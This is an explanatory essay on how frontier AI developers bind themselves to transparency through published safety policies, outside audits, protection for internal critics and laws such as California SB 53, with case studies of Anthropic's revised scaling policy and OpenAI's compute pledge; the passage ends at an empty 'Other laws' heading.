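# How AI developers bind themselves to transparency: public commitments, outside audits and protection for internal critics

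## What does it mean for an AI developer to bind itself to transparency?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, publish promises about how they will behave. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks a company tests its models for and what it will do at each level of risk. Others concern openness, such as a pledge to publish test results or to let outside experts see evidence that the public cannot. But a company can usually rewrite its own policy, and it will be most tempted to do so when the policy matters most. To bind itself, the company has to act now to make breaking the promise later either impossible or damaging to itself. Social scientists call this a precommitment. If it works, it produces a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because a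 breach would probably come to light and would hurt the company more than it helped.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea of binding oneself much of its modern form. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 doesn't help him, because the seller knows he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller can see that. But Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment of this kind is therefore only as firm as the third party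 who holds it, which matters when that party is an auditor paid by the AI developer.

Schelling's buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over someone else. People also bind themselves to guard against their own future choices, a use Schelling had turned to by the time he looked back on his work in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. In the standard example, from Homer, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. The political theorist Jon Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists what people protect themselves against in this way, including passion, a change of preferences and inconsistency over time. To do so, they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or arrange not to know that it exists. A developer can hardly remove the option of releasing a model it has already trained.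 More realistically, it could accept a fine for breaking its policy or a notice period before a change to the policy takes effect.

Elster came to doubt how far the idea of self-binding carries over from a person to an institution. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits his change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that nobody in politics tries to tie his own hands, only other people's. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view that self-binding is the essence of making a constitution. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A company is more like a state than a single person, so the executives who sign a safety policy may be binding their successors, their staff or, if they lobby to have the policy made law, their competitors. That is no reason to dismiss the policy, because a company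 in a race may sensibly refuse to bind itself unless its rivals do the same.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, Ulysses gave his sailors an order in advance and warned them that he would later contradict it. But employees of an AI company may face a published policy and a launch schedule that conflict, both from the same management, with no instruction about which takes priority.

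### Why a sincere promise can fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why even a sincere promise may collapse. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them becomes the best available policy. People foresee this, build their houses, and get their levees. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that later choices will be made the same way. The best overall plan usually fails that test. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

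In Kydland and Prescott's model, the problem arises even though the policymaker considers the whole future at every step, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of them shaped earlier decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written to explain the pair's economics prize, adds that the problem can arise even when the government and citizens share the same aims and there is no unforeseen shock. The public works out that a government free to change its plan will do so, and stops believing the announcement. Everyone ends up worse off than if the government had been able to commit. In the flood case, a law against building on the plain is an effective remedy.

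AI developers are in much the same position. A company writes its safety policy while the dangerous model is still hypothetical. The promise then demands little of the company and immediately earns it goodwill from customers, regulators and the researchers it hopes to hire. Keeping the promise becomes hard later, perhaps when a test comes back badly three weeks before a launch, or when a rival is about to release something better. By then the company has already had most of the benefit and still has to make all the sacrifices, so it may break a promise it made sincerely.

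The developer's case is worse than the government's in one respect, because anyone can see whether a levee is going up but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see how it tests its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. Developers let some outsiders see non-public material, but mostly under private contracts, and they keep considerable influence over the work's timing, scope and publication.

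*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group that included staff of OpenAI and Google, was an early statement of this problem for AI. Many companies were then adopting ethics principles. The group objected that these principles were not binding, that it was often unclear what they required in practice, and that outsiders could not tell whether a company was following them. They wrote that passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The first of their ten recommendations was a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They also argued that a developer that can verify its competitors'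 conduct has less reason to cut corners for fear that they are doing so.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future dealings worth more than the momentary gain. It is easy to turn this into an inequality. Let b be what a developer gains by breaking a promise, L what it loses if others notice, and p the chance that they do. The expected loss from a breach is p × L. A developer that looks only at its own gains and losses will keep the promise when

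p × L ≥ b.

In an example with invented numbers, a company gains 100 units by breaking its promise and loses 400 if the breach is exposed. The promise holds if the chance of exposure is at least 0.25. Journalists, customers and academics, who see only the finished product, have a 0.1 chance of noticing the breach. An independent audit has a 0.2 chance, as do employees who feel able to speak. If each group notices or misses the breach independently, the chance that outside observers, the audit or both notice it is one minus the chance that both miss it, which is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

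| Who might notice | p | Expected loss (p × L) | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observers alone | 0.1 | 40 | No |
| Outside observers and an audit | 0.28 | 112 | Yes |
| Outside observers, an audit and insiders | 0.424 | about 170 | Yes |
| Outside observers and a weakened audit, with insiders silent | 0.19 | 76 | No |

In the last row, the audit's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 because frightened employees tell the auditor less, in addition to no longer criticizing the company. Auditors learn much of what they know from the people who work there, and Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews among the things an auditor should have access to. The promise fails again, even though nobody has cancelled the audit and the company can still advertise it.

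The gain from a breach, b, can also change after the company makes its promise, which creates time inconsistency. Suppose b is 100 when the company writes its policy and 150 when a rival is about to launch. With an audit alone, the expected loss from a breach is 112, which exceeds the gain at first but not later. If insiders can also speak, the expected loss is 170 and the company still has reason to keep its promise. If b reaches 200, both safeguards together are too weak unless the loss from exposure rises from 400 to about 472. A safeguard that looks sufficient when the company announces its policy may therefore be insufficient later.

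This arithmetic is only a rough guide. Nobody has measured p or L for a real AI company, and the developer acts on its own guess at them, made under pressure. A company convinced that its survival depends on the next model may treat b as practically unlimited. The arithmetic also leaves out conscience, which leads people to keep some promises. And it treats p as fixed, although the developer influences it by deciding which outsiders to let in, what they may publish, and how to treat an employee who complains.

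### The four parts of a binding commitment

The inequality holds only if the company makes a promise that someone could check, a person or body does check it, people inside the company are free to speak, and the company faces a consequence if it is found to have broken its promise.

Outsiders can tell whether a company has broken a promise to publish certain test results before release, but not whether it has broken a promise to "take safety seriously". Schelling gives an example of a vague promise from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency in charge declared that countries with sound policies would get more money and the others less. Because it had not fixed the base amounts, nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not very believable. Vague wording also helps a party that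 wants to get out of a promise, since it can reinterpret what it said and deny that it has conceded anything. However, a precise promise may not cover what people care about. Schelling points out that when people cannot observe what they care about, they have to bargain over something they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman on sales and not on effort. A developer can promise to run a test and publish a report, but it cannot promise in the same checkable way that its model is safe, and it may do exactly what it promised while safety gets worse.

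In a third-party audit, an independent body uses non-public information to check whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. An evaluation, which may form part of an audit, tests only what a model can do or how it behaves, and may reveal little about the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents would not replace audits, because many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence the findings deserve. Some developers have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company for a period with access close to an employee's.

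Internal critics are employees, contractors and former employees who raise concerns about the company's conduct. They may know that a test was skipped before an auditor thinks to ask about it. They are also the easiest people for a company to silence, by dismissing them, sidelining them, or having them sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticise it.

Schelling recalls that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. This right is useful to anyone who needs to borrow money or sign a contract, because a lender who can sue has a reason to lend. Similarly, a developer that accepts legal liability for its published promises can make promises that others will believe. Reputation can also make promises believable, but only if the public knows both what the company promised and what it did. Brundage and colleagues conceded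 in 2020, however, that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

Binding itself to transparency reduces a developer's flexibility, which the public would sometimes want it to keep. A company writing a policy for models that do not yet exist may later discover that it has promised the wrong test. It needs some way to revise the promise, but a company could use the same process to escape a promise that is merely inconvenient.

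### Who is involved

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models and has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes its own framework. Outside the companies, the non-profit METR measures what models can do and the risks they pose, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn parts of the companies' published promises into legal duties. The internal critics include three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI is disputed.

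AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for audits and designs methods for them. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, lead author on both the 2020 and 2026 papers, used to work at OpenAI. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its money comes from foundations, an AI insurance company and individual donors, including several current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides the majority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have offered it free use of their models, a small benefit, but one that an audit standard would require an auditor to declare.

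## How well have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made safety promises to the Biden administration. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Some are fairly concrete, such as a promise to report publicly on every significant new model within the document's scope, including the safety tests the company ran. Others are very loose, such as one in which companies "commit generally" to protecting children. The administration attached no penalties and described the promises as a first step towards binding rules.

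### What sixteen companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement, which was high for yes-or-no questions, to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

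OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The average company scored about 53%, but average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
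| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for securing weights as 17% in their summary, with eleven companies at zero, but as 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because one company, Palantir, scores 0% in the text and 100% in the score tables. Securing weights is the lowest-scoring commitment on either figure.

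A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores can also overstate how well companies did. Many received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Meta got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even where a company also did things that worked against the same goal.

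The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because a company that would have tested its models anyway scores the same as one that started because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

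The researchers' main criticism is that the companies made public promises, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public what had happened. When companies did report on themselves, the researchers sometimes disagreed with them. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but didn't say whether these covered flaws in its AI systems. The researchers propose that each promise should make clear what would count as keeping it and suit the kind of company making it, and that the company should publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what it did.

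The study's evidence is almost two years old, so it is a poor guide to how any one company behaves today. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the voluntary commitments. The signatories had said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The new laws in California, New York and the European Union do so only partly. Companies are still making voluntary promises, and six technology companies signed a new White House accord in September 2026.

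### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when capabilities advance faster than safety procedures.

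The pledge always allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exceptions, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Many people still took the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

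Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and omits the pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plan includes maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, which are mainly filters and access controls against weapons-related misuse, plus security for the model weights. The harder measures, such as security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

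Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would hold back until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Second, if all its relevant competitors could make such an argument, it would wait until it could too. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

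Anthropic has replaced the pause with disclosure. Every three to six months it is to publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions serious enough to stop readers from judging its conclusions. At the launch of version 3.0, Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review.

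The change came as Anthropic's models approached one of the old thresholds. Under the previous policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its web page for policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

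### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It says that if one stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

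Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new policy, adds that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but that the thresholds had not worked this way. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. According to the research organisation RAND, nobody could currently achieve some of the security that the higher levels seemed to require.

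Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) rather than presenting it as a regrettable concession. He thinks rigid promises about a fast-changing technology often turn out to be wrong, and that staff then work to satisfy the wording instead of reducing risk. He worries, for example, that the push to protect model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work. He also thinks the old rules put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If declaring that a model has crossed a line could force a company to stop work for years, assessors have a strong reason not to declare it.

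That is a serious problem, but Anthropic could have dealt with it without dropping the promise, by handing the decision about thresholds to someone with less at stake. Anthropic suggests in its own policy that third parties would ideally judge developers' safety arguments, but notes that no well-established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to work with outside reviewers would help to create such organisations.

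Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear result. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with weapons if the policy hadn't forced several departments to cooperate. This is the account of someone closely involved, and he isn't sure the effort was worthwhile. Still, it is evidence that a promise may change what a company does, even if the company can revise it later.

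### Is revising a promise the same as breaking it?

Most critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old pledge regardless of the consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. But he argues that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make trust between developers and governments harder to build. He also rejects the claim that the old exit clause already allowed the change. That clause let Anthropic relax the pledge if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability first without proper safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk, whereas now Anthropic may get there first.

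The argument continued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in the comments under a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that a commitment the company can change at any time does not bind it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had defended the policy in 2023 by pointing to its explicit pause conditions, replied that he had called those conditions clear but had not said they would never change. Karnofsky said he would have expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He said there was probably some truth in the claim that people had relied on the pledge, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

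Anthropic has a good case that it kept to the letter of its policy. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published this revision with its reasons. An open revision is also much better for outsiders than a secret breach, because they learn that the company has dropped the promise while they can still respond, and the company has to face their criticism. In the previous section's inequality, the chance of detection is 1 because the company reports itself, so the only question is whether the loss of trust outweighs the gain.

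Anthropic's pledge to pause if it had to mattered most in the situations where the company would want to get out of it. Someone who took a job there or held back criticism because of that pledge is in the same position whether the company revises it or breaks it. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change any policy at all. That seems right, but somebody has to judge the reasons. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company doesn't have to give advance notice, and it published this version on the day it took effect. A waiting period, or a rule that changes don't apply to models already in training, would make a revision look much less like a way out of the pledge.

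Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They prefer an honest policy to one that the company would have abandoned under pressure, and they value the Risk Reports. Yet they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. It clarified that it could still choose to pause, and it allowed the Trust to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer.

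### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, meaning how to keep AI systems much cleverer than people under human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and study models, and researchers at AI companies compete for it more than for any other resource.

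The promise is hard to check even though it includes a number, because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured by that date or how it would divide the share over the four years. It could mean a fifth of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, or only a twentieth each year. Because the base was fixed in 2023, even the larger amount would be a shrinking part of the company's total as it bought more chips.

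Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come near 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but Altman gave no figure for compute. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still spend the promised amount on alignment research by other teams, but outsiders have no way to tell. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not keep its promise to the team, though that evidence comes from people who had left or wouldn't give their names.

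### Late and missing model reports

A missing report is easier to spot. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card about three weeks after the release, and the first version had little detail. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier.

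Whether either company broke its promise to the White House depends on the wording of the commitment. Signatories agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The text contains no exception for experimental releases, which counts against Google, but it also sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks late still counts. The July 2023 version covers only models more powerful than anything then on the market. OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 fits that limit, but the limit would also let a company slightly behind its rivals release its best model yet without reporting on it. When the next eight companies signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

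A three-week delay matters more for a report on a model than for most documents, because the public is using the model all that time. If the report revealed a problem, it would be too late to affect the decision to release the model.

### Which kinds of promise held

The contrast is sharpest within the White House commitment on public reporting. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations, according to the score tables of Wang and colleagues. Companies also did well on promises to join organizations. All of them got the point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

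When a promise is specific, even small failures tend to be visible, whereas a promise to empower safety teams is too vague for a company to report a comparable lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal in each case and extended the interval to six months.

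Developers have done worst at keeping promises about distant and expensive things. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, explaining that capabilities don't arrive in neat steps. That May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, saying that the threats in question did not warrant it. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the company relaxed each requirement when it was due or nearly due.

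Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place even though they took a great deal of work, so effort alone doesn't explain which promises developers keep. But those safeguards were near-term and fairly well defined, and Anthropic says it could achieve them alone at reasonable cost. The roadmap goals it had met by April 2026 were smaller. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report. Altman's September 2026 pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators can at least be checked, but it is too recent to judge.

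All this evidence is biased, because outsiders can confirm that a company kept a promise only where they can see what it did. Some companies may have excellent security that they never describe, and others may have broken promises without anyone noticing. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise, to stop work on a valuable model while competitors carried on, before it was tested.

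## What can make a published promise binding?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had a right to stop it or to claim anything from it afterwards. A developer that wants others to believe its promises has to give someone else the power to enforce them. How binding a promise is depends on who can enforce it, whether they have any reason to, and how hard it would be for the company to withdraw.

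### What a company can do on its own

A board of directors can assign a committee of its members to oversee safety. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that all six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to board oversight. Such a committee can question managers and, if the board allows it, block a release. But the board can usually change the committee's members, reduce its powers or abolish it by an ordinary vote.

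Shareholders have some power to make a board take oversight seriously. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, they can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware judge allowed such a suit to proceed in 2021, partly because Boeing's board had had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing itself. Such suits rarely succeed, and shareholders brought this one only after the crashes.

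OpenAI's safety committee has firmer backing. A non-profit controlled the company, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed its plan to restructure in 2025. In an agreement with them, OpenAI committed to keep the committee within the non-profit and to let it halt a release. If OpenAI tried to take that power away, it would have to deal with both attorneys general as well as its own directors.

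Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public-benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This helps a board that wants to delay a profitable model, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over the lost profit, but it does much less to force a reluctant board to delay. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public whom the company has put at risk cannot. The shareholders who sue generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, and judges give directors wide latitude.

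A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Delaware dropped its requirement for a two-thirds shareholder vote in 2020, so a company there now needs only the approval of its board and a majority of its shares. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up that status by May 2024, but the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

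Anthropic has gone further by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a share of the board that grows over time to a majority. The trustees hold a special class of shares and have no financial stake in the company. Directors would otherwise answer only to investors, but the trustees can replace those who ignore the company's mission. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public can't. If a costly promise threatened the value of everyone's shares, the investors who could undo the arrangement would also have the most to gain from undoing it.

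Change logs and notice periods are easier to adopt. A change log lists each amendment to a policy with its date and the reason for it, so readers can see what the company has removed without comparing old copies. A notice period requires the company to announce an amendment in advance, perhaps by 60 days, so that employees, customers and legislators can object while the old rule still applies. However, nobody can enforce a notice period that exists only in the company's own policy, and the company could delete it before making other changes. The policy should at least require the same notice before the company removes the notice period itself.

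Contracts can give outsiders rights that the company cannot cancel alone. A contract could let a business customer leave with a refund if the developer weakens its safety policy, or let an auditor publish a finding after a fixed time even if the developer objects. Courts will enforce such terms, but usually only for someone the contract gives rights to, and the parties can often agree to change the contract before an outsider has relied on it. Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, since the seller could pay the third party to release him from his commitment. American courts also tend to refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the foreseeable harm, so a developer can't rely on a contract to forfeit a billion dollars if it skips a test. A contract works best when the other party would suffer from a breach and has no wish to please the company. An insurer fits that description better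 than an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year.

### The case against rigid promises

Keeping an old promise isn't always good. The promise may turn out to be the wrong one, as Karnofsky said of rigid rules in a fast-changing field. If the first developer to commit accepts a six-month delay and its rivals don't, it also loses customers and researchers, and the public may be no safer because people use the rivals' models instead.

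A developer can make its promise conditional. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, ties delay to what competitors can show about their own safety. A conditional promise is less likely to become absurd and less of a burden on the company. But someone has to decide whether the condition holds, and Anthropic itself judges whether a competitor is close behind. A company would have less room to excuse itself if the condition were something outsiders could observe, such as a rival's public release of a model, or if a third party ruled on it.

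A company can also allow itself exceptions to a promise, as long as it has to announce each one publicly. New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 is a good model. The law gave the bank the task of keeping prices stable and made it hard for politicians to pressure it in private. Ministers could still set a different goal for up to a year, but only through a formal order that they had to publish and lay before parliament. This let them respond to an emergency, but at some political risk.

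An escape clause of this kind works only if the company expects to lose more from a secret breach than from using the clause. In the first section's invented example, a developer loses 400 units if a breach is exposed. Suppose it loses 120 in trust if it uses the clause openly. With outside observers and an audit, the chance of exposure is 0.28, so a secret breach loses it 112 on average, and a developer that wants to escape its promise does slightly better by cheating. If employees can also speak freely, the average loss from a secret breach rises to about 170, and the developer will use the clause instead. It will keep the promise when it would gain less than 120 by escaping it, because it would lose more than that gain either way. So a company that wants flexibility has a reason to welcome audits and internal critics, since without them nobody can be sure it would use the clause instead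 of breaking the promise in secret.

Joint commitments deal more directly with the disadvantage of going first. A developer could sign a promise now that takes effect only once three named competitors have signed the same text, just as many treaties take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. Each signatory then knows it won't be bound alone. It still needs to see whether the others are complying, and companies that agree to hold back products may break competition law. Both problems are easier to solve with a government involved. A statute binds every company it covers on the same day, and a company's board can't vote to withdraw from it.

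### How California holds a developer to its own policy

*California SB 53* (2025) is the clearest case of a law that gives force to a company's own promises. The Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR's July 2026 comparison of the new frontier AI laws, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

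A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses third parties and protects its model weights. Catastrophic risk means roughly the death or injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping human control.

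Under SB 53, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

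If the developer departs from its framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness. No one else can bring the case. The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. An honest mistake that was reasonable in the circumstances is not penalized.

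SB 53 therefore fills two gaps in the voluntary promises. A public official can now enforce the policy, and a company that misses one of its own requirements can't simply say it has changed its mind about that release. The company can still change the policy for the future, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It does not have to give advance notice or get the state to approve its reasons.

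The law also doesn't set a level of safety that a framework must reach, and companies have an incentive to write vaguely. A company that promises a particular test before every release can break the law by skipping it, while a promise to "consider appropriate testing" carries much less legal risk. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a different document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The ban on misleading statements can still apply to what Anthropic says about the voluntary policy, but a departure from that policy isn't automatically a departure from the compliance framework.

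A fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. It would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category, and far less for the leading developers, so it adds little to the loss from a breach in the earlier inequality. The law probably matters more because it forces companies to publish documents that others can check, which makes a breach more likely to be discovered, and because a court case brought by the state would be more embarrassing than criticism on a web forum.

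### Other laws

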